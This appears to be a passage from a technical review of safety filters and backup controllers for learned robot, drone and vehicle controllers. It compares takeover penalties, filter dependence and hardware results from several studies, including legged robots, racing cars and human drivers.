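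Some of this applies to the later drone study by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues. Their unfiltered policy kept training after violations, and the fastest filtered versions started only from safe states. They tested safe starts separately and found that these alone greatly improved learning, so takeovers cannot explain all of the faster training. They also tried several penalties for the unfiltered policy and used five seeds, which makes their comparison of final returns fairer.

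### When removing the filter made results worse

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, May 2026) gives more support to training with a filter. The researchers trained policies to choose both a command and how long to hold it before checking the machine again. They measured performance by the average interval between checks, because longer intervals save communication and computing. The filter predicts the state at the end of the interval. If the machine would tilt too far, a simple backup acts for the shortest interval allowed.

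The table gives average intervals over three training runs with DQN, an off-policy algorithm. "Penalty alone" means the same check triggered a penalty but no takeover.

| Machine | Filter and penalty | Penalty alone | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.304 s | 0.266 s |
| Cart and pole | 0.308 s | 0.149 s | 0.167 s |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 0.281 s | 0.188 s | 0.222 s |

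Removing the filter and its penalty shortened the intervals by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84. The figures in the table come from the best version of each policy saved during training. With the filter, those versions triggered it on no more than 2 percent of steps on average, so most of its benefit probably came during training. The final versions for the cart and the quadrotor were worse, with intervals of about 0.15 seconds and takeovers on about 12 percent of steps. On two of the machines, the penalty alone (middle column) did worse than using neither the filter nor the penalty, which suggests that the takeovers themselves helped. This comparison is inexact because the penalty's weight adjusted itself during training when the penalty was used alone. On a quadrotor with 12 state variables, trained with SAC, removing the filter roughly doubled the tilting and did not shorten the interval.

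In a separate test, Haroon and colleagues kept the filter but fixed the pendulum's interval at 0.40 seconds, so the policy could learn only the command. The filter took over on 80.6 percent of steps, and because each takeover used the shortest interval, the average interval fell to 0.118 seconds. A policy that could also choose the interval averaged 0.396 seconds with no takeovers. Training through a filter helps little if the policy cannot change what triggers the filter. On the other two machines, fixing the interval made little difference. Each result comes from a single training run.

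PPO did badly in this study, although Hamilton and colleagues had found that it benefited more than SAC. Its best average interval on the pendulum was about 0.09 seconds. The size of the penalty may explain the difference. Haroon and colleagues deducted 100 points per takeover, while a policy could earn at most about 10 points per step in the pendulum comparison. In the docking tasks, the penalty was 0.001 points per takeover, and a successful docking earned 1 point. Haroon and colleagues say off-policy algorithms learn more easily from rare, large penalties like theirs because these algorithms can reuse stored experience.

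### Shields that learn what to block

Training can suffer if the filter blocks actions that the policy needs to try. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) studied a shield that starts with no model of the machine and builds one from the agent's experience. The shield removes actions that resemble those that led to trouble before. The agent chooses among the remaining actions, so there is no backup controller.

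Waga and colleagues ran each of seven simulated tasks 30 times. The shield reduced the number of training episodes with unwanted behaviour in every task, but its effect on the final policy was mixed. The average reward rose from 376 to 622 in a car race and from −148 to −93 in a taxi task, and it rose slightly in three others. It fell from 0.37 to 0.07 in a grid with two robots and from 0.93 to 0.67 in a task where a robot had to stay on a pavement.

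In the last two tasks, the final policies were also less safe than those trained without a shield. Waga and colleagues think the shield generalised too broadly and blocked useful exploration. If a conservative shield always stops a policy from trying a safe action, the policy cannot learn that action's value, and removing the shield after training does not supply the missing experience.

### When a takeover penalty helps

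In principle, a takeover penalty need not reduce the best achievable return. For any policy running through a filter, there is another policy that proposes the actions the filter would have executed. If the filter accepts its own substitutes, as a perfect filter does, this second policy produces the same behavior without ever incurring the penalty.

A policy with some randomness cannot act right at the filter's limit without triggering takeovers. Suppose the best safe acceleration is at the filter's cap and the policy's choices have a standard deviation of 0.1. If its average choice is at the cap, it triggers a takeover half the time. To trigger one on only 1 percent of steps, its average choice has to be 0.23 below the cap. A heavy penalty on takeovers therefore trains the policy to keep its own margin in addition to the filter's.

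Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested four penalty weights on their simulated drone, whose best path runs along the safety limits.

| Penalty weight | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

Raising the weight from 1 to 10 removed most of the dependence and lowered the filtered return by 3.4 points, much less than the spread of about 14. On a real drone, where the spreads were less than 2 points, the same change lowered the return from 316.1 to 305.5. In simulation, a weight of 100 lowered the return by another 8 points, but it made commands slightly smoother and led to fewer violations without the filter. Even drones that earned a high return without the filter broke the safety limits.

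Krasowski and colleagues found a clearer benefit on a quadrotor that had to hover in place. Averaged over five learning algorithms with ten seeds each, storing the proposed action with a penalty gave the fewest takeovers and the highest reward, above even the average for the unfiltered policies. Storing the executed action helped when the filter corrected the proposed action but hurt when the filter replaced it completely, especially under PPO. Hovering is an easy case for a penalty because the drone's goal lies well inside the safe set and avoiding takeovers does not conflict with reaching it.

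A takeover penalty can also punish safe behaviour if the filter is too cautious. In 2D docking, agents trained without a filter broke the speed limit on about one step per episode, but the precomputed correcting filter changed their commands on 135 steps. A takeover penalty would have counted against them on nearly all of these steps, though most of the commands were probably harmless.

These results support a small or moderate penalty when a good policy can do the task without triggering the filter. The case for a penalty is weaker when the best path runs along the boundary or the filter often takes over needlessly. None of the results support storing executed actions for PPO when a backup replaces the command.

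### Whether dependence matters if the filter stays on

Dependence on the filter does not lower the return as long as the same filter keeps working. By the optimality theorem, a policy acting through a perfect filter can propose unsafe actions and still be optimal, because the filter will change them. Zhang and colleagues therefore put no safety term in the task reward. Wu and colleagues pair each policy with the filter it trained under and expect the policy to learn to avoid unnecessary overrides because they hurt its play. In 2D docking, the agents that depended most on the filter were also the most successful while it was on.

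The disadvantage appears when the filter is unavailable. With the precomputed correcting filter in 2D docking, unpenalised agents succeeded in 95.7 percent of trials with the filter and 23.2 percent without it. Penalised agents succeeded in 93.3 percent with it and 79.7 percent without it. If the filter is off for whole missions at random, the unpenalised agents succeed more often overall only when this happens in fewer than about 4 percent of missions. This comparison counts only successful dockings, and a single failure may be far more serious on a real spacecraft, which would favour the penalised agents even if the filter were off less often.

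Errors in the filter also matter more when the policy depends on it. With the precomputed switching filter in 2D docking, unpenalised agents triggered 242 takeovers per episode and penalised agents about one. If the filter's model is slightly wrong or its computer sometimes responds late, the filter has many more chances to fail with the unpenalised agents. Relying on the filter brought little benefit here, since the penalised agents docked slightly more often, although they took about twice as long.

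## What has been measured on real machines and with human operators

Most of the figures so far come from simulations, where experimenters can run thousands of episodes and know the machine's exact state. On a real machine, wheels and feet slip, cameras miss obstacles and computers respond late. Experiments on real machines are also much smaller. Tests on legged robots often have only ten runs per setting, and many record whether the robot arrived but not how much the filter delayed it.

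### The boundary between agility and safety

He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built the filter in *Agile But Safe* for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kilograms. The task policy is a neural network that runs to a goal among obstacles at up to 3.1 metres per second. A second network estimates whether the task policy will reach the goal from the current state without a collision. A negative output means that it will, and the backup takes over when the output reaches −0.05. Like gatekeeper, this check depends on what will happen under the task policy, not only on whether a backup could still rescue the robot.

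The filter searches for a velocity and turning rate that bring the robot closer to its goal and keep the second network's output below the threshold. The backup, called the recovery policy, then carries them out instead of just stopping the robot. The task policy regains control as soon as the output falls below the threshold. He and colleagues also trained the recovery policy to hold a low stance from which the task policy can smoothly resume running. Both the check and the backup therefore take the task into account, but they rely on learned networks, so there is no proof that the robot stays safe.

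In simulation, the researchers placed eight obstacles in an area of 5.5 by 4 metres, a harder course than most of those used in training. They varied how strongly the reward favoured speed and also trained PPO-Lag, which limits expected failures without using a filter. The table gives averages over three training runs. Speeds include only successful episodes.

| Controller | Reward for speed | Success | Collision | Timeout | Average speed |
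|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | Doubled | 73.3% | 26.1% | 0.6% | 2.55 m/s |
| Task policy alone | Normal | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
| Task policy alone | Halved | 83.2% | 15.5% | 1.3% | 2.04 m/s |
| PPO-Lag | Doubled | 82.5% | 10.9% | 6.6% | 1.69 m/s |
| PPO-Lag | Normal | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 m/s |
| PPO-Lag | Halved | 49.1% | 7.4% | 43.5% | 1.12 m/s |
| Task policy with filter | Doubled | 78.9% | 4.4% | 16.7% | 2.15 m/s |
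| Task policy with filter | Normal | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |
| Task policy with filter | Halved | 85.8% | 2.9% | 11.3% | 1.87 m/s |

In the first six rows, every reduction in collisions comes with a lower speed, a trade-off that He et al. call the agility-safety boundary. The filter improves on this trade-off. At just over 2 metres per second, the robot collided in 5.7 percent of episodes with the filter and 15.5 percent without it. Even the slowest unfiltered policy, at 1.12 metres per second, collided more often than the filtered one.

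With the normal reward, the filter lowered the average speed by 13 percent. This understates the loss, because it leaves out the episodes in which the robot never reached the goal. Collisions fell by 16.0 percentage points, but timeouts rose by 14.2, so the success rate rose by only 1.8 points, less than the variation between training runs. The filter mostly replaced crashes with stalls, which are usually much better but still leave the task unfinished. He and colleagues explain that dense obstacles can trap the robot in a spot where every direct route to the goal is blocked.

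Two further simulations tested the effect of caution and found that the collision signal used to train the second network mattered far more than the takeover threshold. The researchers normally used a signal that rose gradually near obstacles. With an abrupt signal, the robot averaged 2.27 metres per second and timed out in only 3.6 percent of episodes, but collisions rose to 14.7 percent. Moving the takeover threshold anywhere between −0.001 and −0.1 changed the average speed by no more than 0.03 metres per second.

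Adding the filter helped less when the policy was already cautious. For PPO-Lag with the normal reward, collisions fell from 9.1 to 2.8 percent, but success also fell, from 77.4 to 70.5 percent, and the robot slowed from 1.41 to 1.22 metres per second.

The real robot ran in a dim corridor, a furnished hall and an outdoor playground with few obstacles. With the filter, it succeeded in at least 9 of 10 runs in each place. The task policy alone was fastest but collided more often, and PPO-Lag was slower and less safe than the filtered policy, as in simulation. Stalls were rare or absent, probably because these courses were easier than the simulated one. The filtered robot's only collision in the corridor was with an object its vision system had missed, so a better backup or takeover rule would not have prevented it.

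### One filter for several controllers

The check in *Agile But Safe* is trained for one task policy, so designers have to retrain it whenever that policy changes. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (Lin, Peng and Bansal, 2024) presents a filter for the Go1 that works with any task policy. A neural network uses a laser scan of the surroundings to estimate how far the best possible controller could keep the robot from obstacles under the worst disturbance. The filter estimates the range of disturbances by comparing the robot's recent motion with a prediction made two seconds earlier.

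The filter corrects the commanded speed and turning rate when the network's distance estimate falls to 0.49 metres or less. Lin and colleagues chose this margin so that the network would overestimate the distance by more than 0.49 metres in at most 1 percent of validation cases.

The simulations used 100 random courses with four obstacles each, unusual payloads, and floors either more or less slippery than normal. The table shows results for the task policy from *Agile But Safe* and for a simple planner that heads straight for the goal. Speeds and takeover rates are averages over successful runs.

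| Task policy | Filter | Success | Collision | Timeout | Speed | Takeover rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agile policy | None | 75% | 25% | 0% | 2.10 m/s | 0% |
| Agile policy | He and colleagues | 80% | 20% | 0% | 2.03 m/s | 3% |
| Agile policy | New filter, no margin | 81% | 19% | 0% | 1.70 m/s | 28% |
| Agile policy | New filter, full version | 91% | 9% | 0% | 1.22 m/s | 59% |
| Agile policy | New filter, no disturbance estimate | 40% | 35% | 25% | 0.98 m/s | 62% |
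| Straight to goal | None | 20% | 80% | 0% | 1.70 m/s | 0% |
| Straight to goal | New filter, no margin | 45% | 55% | 0% | 1.32 m/s | 28% |
| Straight to goal | New filter, full version | 91% | 8% | 1% | 1.04 m/s | 47% |
| Straight to goal | New filter, no disturbance estimate | 21% | 79% | 0% | 0.93 m/s | 61% |

With the agile policy, adding the margin cut collisions from 19 to 9 percent and speed by 28 percent. With the simple planner, it cut collisions from 55 to 8 percent and speed by 21 percent. A third task policy, which plans its own way round obstacles, no longer collided at all with the margin but was 20 percent slower. These losses are much larger than the 0.5 to 8 percent loss from using a band of grip values in Sahin and colleagues' simulated racing filter. The margin was half a metre, which is wide for a course whose obstacles are centred within a 4-metre square.

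The margin is probably only part of the reason the agile policy lost so much speed. During takeovers, another planner and the recovery policy from *Agile But Safe* drove the robot. The recovery policy had trained on commands of no more than 1.5 metres per second, so the robot had to slow down during a takeover even when it could safely have gone faster.

Again, the takeover rate was a poor guide to performance by itself. With the agile policy, the full filter took over on 59 percent of steps, and the version without a disturbance estimate on 62 percent. Collisions occurred in 9 percent of runs with the full filter and 35 percent of runs without the estimate, and another 25 percent of the runs without it timed out.

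The older filter prevented fewer collisions here than in its own tests, perhaps because it cannot adjust to an unusual payload or floor. It took over on only 3 percent of steps and lowered collisions from 25 to 20 percent.

#### The maze and the oiled floor

Lin and colleagues tested three planners with different walking controllers on the real Go1. The robot had to get through a maze of walls and round obstacles, first on the normal floor and then with an oil-soaked tarpaulin in front of the first obstacle. The table gives successes out of ten runs.

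| Task policy | Normal floor, no filter | Normal floor, new filter | Oiled floor, no filter | Oiled floor, new filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agile policy | 9 | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| Obstacle-avoiding planner, learned gait | 5 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Straight to goal, learned gait | 0 | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| Obstacle-avoiding planner, manufacturer's gait | 5 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Straight to goal, manufacturer's gait | 0 | 9 | 0 | 7 |

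Across all five task policies, the robot completed 21 of 100 runs without the filter and 87 of 100 with it. Of the 13 failures with the filter, ten were collisions and three were timeouts. The filter improved performance here because every collision ended a run and the unfiltered policies collided often.

With the filter from *Agile But Safe*, the agile policy succeeded in nine runs on the normal floor and two on the oiled floor. With the other filter, it succeeded in eight runs on the oiled floor. If the two filters were equally good on oil, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time. On the normal floor, ten runs are too few to show a real difference between scores of 9, 9 and 10.

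Lin and colleagues give no speeds or takeover rates for these runs, so the large slowdown in simulation remains untested on hardware. Excessive caution seems to affect the real robot too. In narrow corridors, it performed well only after they removed the 0.49-metre margin and ignored laser readings outside a 90-degree cone in front of it.

They also found that the filter can treat delays and position errors on real hardware as large disturbances. It then becomes more cautious, and the robot may stall in clutter. This loss of performance would not appear in a simulation with perfect timing and position data. Better sensors or faster computing could reduce it without any change to the backup controller.

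### Planning ahead or reacting quickly

A filter that plans ahead can find a more efficient way out of danger but takes longer to compute it. In *Layered Safety*, Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues (2026) tested this tradeoff by rolling balls at a Unitree Go2, another four-legged robot, and at a Unitree G1 humanoid. Their predictive filter plans a short sequence of safe velocities close to the commanded one, while their real-time filter corrects only the current velocity. The multistage filter passes the predictive filter's output through the real-time filter before the robot acts on it.

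The table shows how often each robot avoided the balls. Each percentage appears to come from ten trials.

| Robot and obstacle | Predictive | Real-time | Multistage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, one ball at 1.0 m/s | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Go2, one ball at 1.5 m/s | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| Go2, two balls at 1.0 m/s | 70% | 40% | 90% |
| Go2, three balls at 1.5 m/s | 70% | 50% | 80% |
| G1 humanoid, one ball at 1.1 m/s | 60% | 100% | 100% |

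The predictive filter tended to make the robot step sideways, while the real-time filter made it back away. Yamaguchi and colleagues attribute the predictive filter's failures to its slow updates. The real-time filter failed because it did not look ahead and its model left out the robot's speed limits, so the robot could not dodge fast balls.

This study also compared each filter with an estimate of the best safe behaviour, which is rare in hardware tests. The researchers simulated a robot that knew about the obstacles in advance and calculated the smallest total squared deviation from the commanded velocity that would avoid them. The paper defines its score as the measured deviation divided by this minimum, but all its scores are below 1 and higher scores count as better, so the division was probably the other way round.

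If so, the total squared deviation for the slow ball was about 8 times the ideal under the predictive filter, 10 times under the multistage filter and 15 times under the real-time filter. These figures are squared, so typical deviations were about three to four times the ideal. Some of the excess was unavoidable, since a real robot cannot respond to the ball before its sensors detect it. Adding the real-time stage to the predictive filter raised the squared deviation by about a fifth for the slow ball and about 15 percent for the fast ball. The success rate for the fast ball rose from 60 to 100 percent.

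#### Changing where the feet land

*Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) also used a Go2, but its filter changes the robot's planned footholds, not its velocity. The filter simulates the next few steps with a full physics model. If it predicts a collision, it searches for safer footholds close to the planned ones. The learned walking policy keeps running 50 times a second while the search runs in the background.

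In simulation, longer searches often made the robot less safe. In tests of three search methods, doubling the number of search rounds from three to six raised the number of time steps in which the robot touched an obstacle from about 30 to between 46 and 51. Planning time rose from less than 0.3 seconds to more than 0.5, so the robot had moved by the time each plan was ready. This delay illustrates the objection to DMPS, whose planner took 0.4 seconds per takeover.

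On the real robot, looking eight steps ahead changed the planned footholds less than looking six steps ahead, but it increased the planning time from about 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. Every hardware run succeeded, although the robot depended on a cable to an external computer, and the method assumes the obstacles' positions and shapes are known beforehand. Shirwatkar and colleagues measure deviation from the planned footholds, so their results show how much the filter interferes but not how much longer the robot takes to reach its goal.

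### Small cars and planners that expect the filter

*A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues, 2021) describes an early hardware demonstration that filtered a driver's commands to a 1:28-scale car. Eighty times a second, the filter planned a path for the next 0.75 seconds. The path had to stay on the track and end in an ellipsoid of safe states around the centre line. Among the paths that met these conditions, the filter chose the one whose first command was closest to the driver's.

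Tearle and colleagues had a person drive one lap with a joystick, at first normally and then deliberately missing corners and swerving towards the wall. The filter hardly changed the normal commands, and it kept the car on the track when the driving became dangerous. They then used the filter while a neural network learned to copy an expert controller. The filter made many corrections in the first training episode but almost no large ones a few episodes later. The network was learning from the expert's commands, so the drop in corrections doesn't show that it learned from the takeovers. The paper plots the car's path and the corrections but doesn't give lap times, which would show whether the filter slowed the car.

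Borquez, Raus and colleagues (2025), in *DualGuard MPPI*, measured speed. Their task policy is a planner that simulates many random variations of its current plan at every control step and averages them. The weights are proportional to exp(−*S*/λ), where *S* is a variation's cost and λ sets how strongly the average favours low-cost variations. Variations that hit an obstacle have a high cost and barely affect the average, so the computation used to simulate them is mostly wasted.

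DualGuard applies the filter inside each simulated variation, so all the variations are safe and the planner can choose among them by performance alone. It still needs a filter on the final command, because averaging safe variations can produce an unsafe command, as can blending two controllers.

In the first simulation, a car had to cross a 10-metre square with 40 obstacles at a fixed speed. The table shows the outcomes of 100 trials when the planner considered 1,000 variations per step and when it considered 60.

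| Where the filter acts | Success, 1,000 variations | Timeout | Collision | Success, 60 variations | Timeout | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, penalty for obstacles | 49 | 1 | 50 | 11 | 0 | 89 |
| Final command only | 80 | 20 | 0 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Planning and final command | 99 | 1 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 0 |

Both filtered versions used the same safe set and the same switching rule for the final command, so the filter permitted the same behaviour in both. The 19 extra timeouts in the second row therefore came from the planner. This loss is part of the J3 − J4 gap, and the designers recovered it without a better backup or a larger certified set. The benefit was smaller for a simulated quadrotor, where timeouts fell from 32 to 25 in 100 trials.

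Borquez and colleagues then drove a small remote-controlled car for three laps with each method. The cost in the last column penalises both driving slowly and straying from the centre line, and is scaled so that DualGuard's is 1.

| Method | Average speed | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle penalty, filter on final command | 1.03 m/s | 1.19 |
| Penalty for leaving the safe set, filter on final command | 1.04 m/s | 1.16 |
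| Shield-MPPI, which penalises and repairs loss of safety margin | 1.04 m/s | 1.10 |
| DualGuard | 1.10 m/s | 1.00 |

DualGuard was 6 to 7 percent faster than the other methods that stayed on the track. The versions without a filter averaged only about 1.0 metre per second and left the track at a tight corner. Of the hardware results here, this one most directly supports the claim that a task policy loses less performance when it takes its filter into account. The evidence is still limited, because each method was tested in only one three-lap run and DualGuard's speed varied by 0.11 metres per second around its average.

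The better planning took 2.5 milliseconds of computing time per step instead of about 1.8, within the 20 available. But the safe set has to be computed beforehand, which is practical for a fixed track and much harder for surroundings that change quickly.

### Fallback on a pendulum and a rover

Neural networks usually run on complex software that can stall, crash or come under attack. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) put the network and the backup controller on the same computer but isolated them, so that a fault in the network's software would not stop the backup.

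They first tested this on a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor balances upright at the end of a rotating arm. The certified set is an ellipsoid in four variables, *x*ᵀ*Px* < 1. The backup takes over when the state leaves the ellipsoid or the network's commands stop arriving on time. After an excursion, it hands control back when *x*ᵀ*Px* falls below 0.1. This smaller ellipsoid is about a third as wide as the certified set in each direction, so it has only 1 percent of the four-dimensional volume.

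In the trial, someone pushes the pendulum and the network drives it towards instability. The backup then takes over, brings it back towards upright and returns control to the network. The small inner region probably reduced performance only slightly, because balancing is both the task and the safe behaviour. A robot that has to travel somewhere could lose much more time while its backup returned it to such a small region.

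Nesti and colleagues checked only the pendulum's current state, although they note that a guarantee requires predicting the next one. They left out the prediction to save computing time and relied instead on a safety margin, because the ellipsoid was much smaller than the region from which the backup could recover.

Nesti and colleagues' second machine was an AgileX Scout Mini, a four-wheeled rover that had to drive down a corridor without hitting the walls or obstacles. Its monitor used distance zones measured by a laser scanner instead of a computed ellipsoid. They conclude that the fallback prevented faults on both machines. This supports the safety case, but estimating the performance cost would also require travel times with and without takeovers.

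### When a person is the task policy

A human driver notices takeovers and may react to them. An abrupt takeover can leave the driver unsure who is in control, a problem known as automation surprise. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 83 people in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator, using a steering wheel and pedals. The study compared driving with no filter, with a filter that overrides the driver at the last moment, and with a "human-centred" filter that makes smoother corrections.

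Both filters depend on a neural network that learned from driving in the simulator, without equations for the car's motion. For a state *x* and a command *u*, it estimates

Q(*x*, *u*) = the smallest safety margin the car will have if it applies *u* now and then drives as safely as possible

The last-moment filter does not intervene until even the best command would leave no margin, then replaces the driver's command with the safest one. The human-centred filter intervenes earlier and looks for an acceptable command close to the driver's. Like Sahin and colleagues' racing filter, it limits how quickly the margin may shrink.

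The human-centred filter made driving safer and more satisfying than driving unassisted, without reducing drivers' comfort or sense of control. It also gave drivers more comfort, satisfaction and sense of control than the last-moment filter did, and it prevented failures at least as well. The differences were statistically significant.

The last-moment filter gives drivers complete freedom for as long as possible, yet they felt less in control with it. A filter's permissiveness is usually defined by how many safe commands it refuses, which leaves out how sudden or surprising its interventions are. Such interventions may also matter in real cars like the one Sahin and colleagues tested, whose filter often reversed the driver's steering near the edge of the corridor. However, people in a simulator face no physical danger and may drive differently in a real car. Drivers can also be more satisfied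 without being faster.

### The limits of hardware evidence

After ten successes in ten runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. After nine successes, it could be as high as 39 percent. Tests of this size can reveal large differences, such as the one between zero and nine successes in the Go1's maze. But reliably distinguishing a filter that succeeds 90 percent of the time from one that succeeds 95 percent would take more than 400 runs with each. Small losses of performance are just as hard to detect unless the experimenter measures time or speed precisely on the same course.

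Average speeds can also mislead when they include only successful runs. Suppose a robot faces five open courses and five cluttered ones. Without a filter, it averages 2 metres per second on the open courses and crashes on the cluttered ones. With a filter, it keeps the same speed on the open courses and finishes the cluttered ones at 1 metre per second. Its average over successful runs falls from 2 to 1.5, although the filter didn't slow it on any course it could finish without one. If a filter makes the robot stall, the average can instead understate the slowdown, because the slowest runs drop out. In their simulations, Borquez and colleagues avoided this bias by comparing costs only on trials that every method completed, and they reported timeouts separately.

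Even a fair comparison with an unfiltered policy does not show the best performance that can be achieved safely, which may be higher or lower than the unfiltered policy's. Yamaguchi and colleagues came closest to providing that reference with their simulated ideal, but it had information no real robot could have had. In Desai and colleagues' drone tests, nobody timed the fastest safe flight. Hardware results can therefore show that one filter loses less performance than another, but they rarely show how much of the remaining loss is avoidable.

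Comparing takeover rates across these studies would be even less informative. Lin and colleagues counted filter activity only in successful simulated runs, while Sahin and colleagues measured their 84.1 percent with a driver who was trying to leave the corridor. Counting modified commands also gives a slight steering correction the same weight as an emergency stop. Even if the studies defined takeovers identically, the rates would depend on the task policies and courses as well as the filters.
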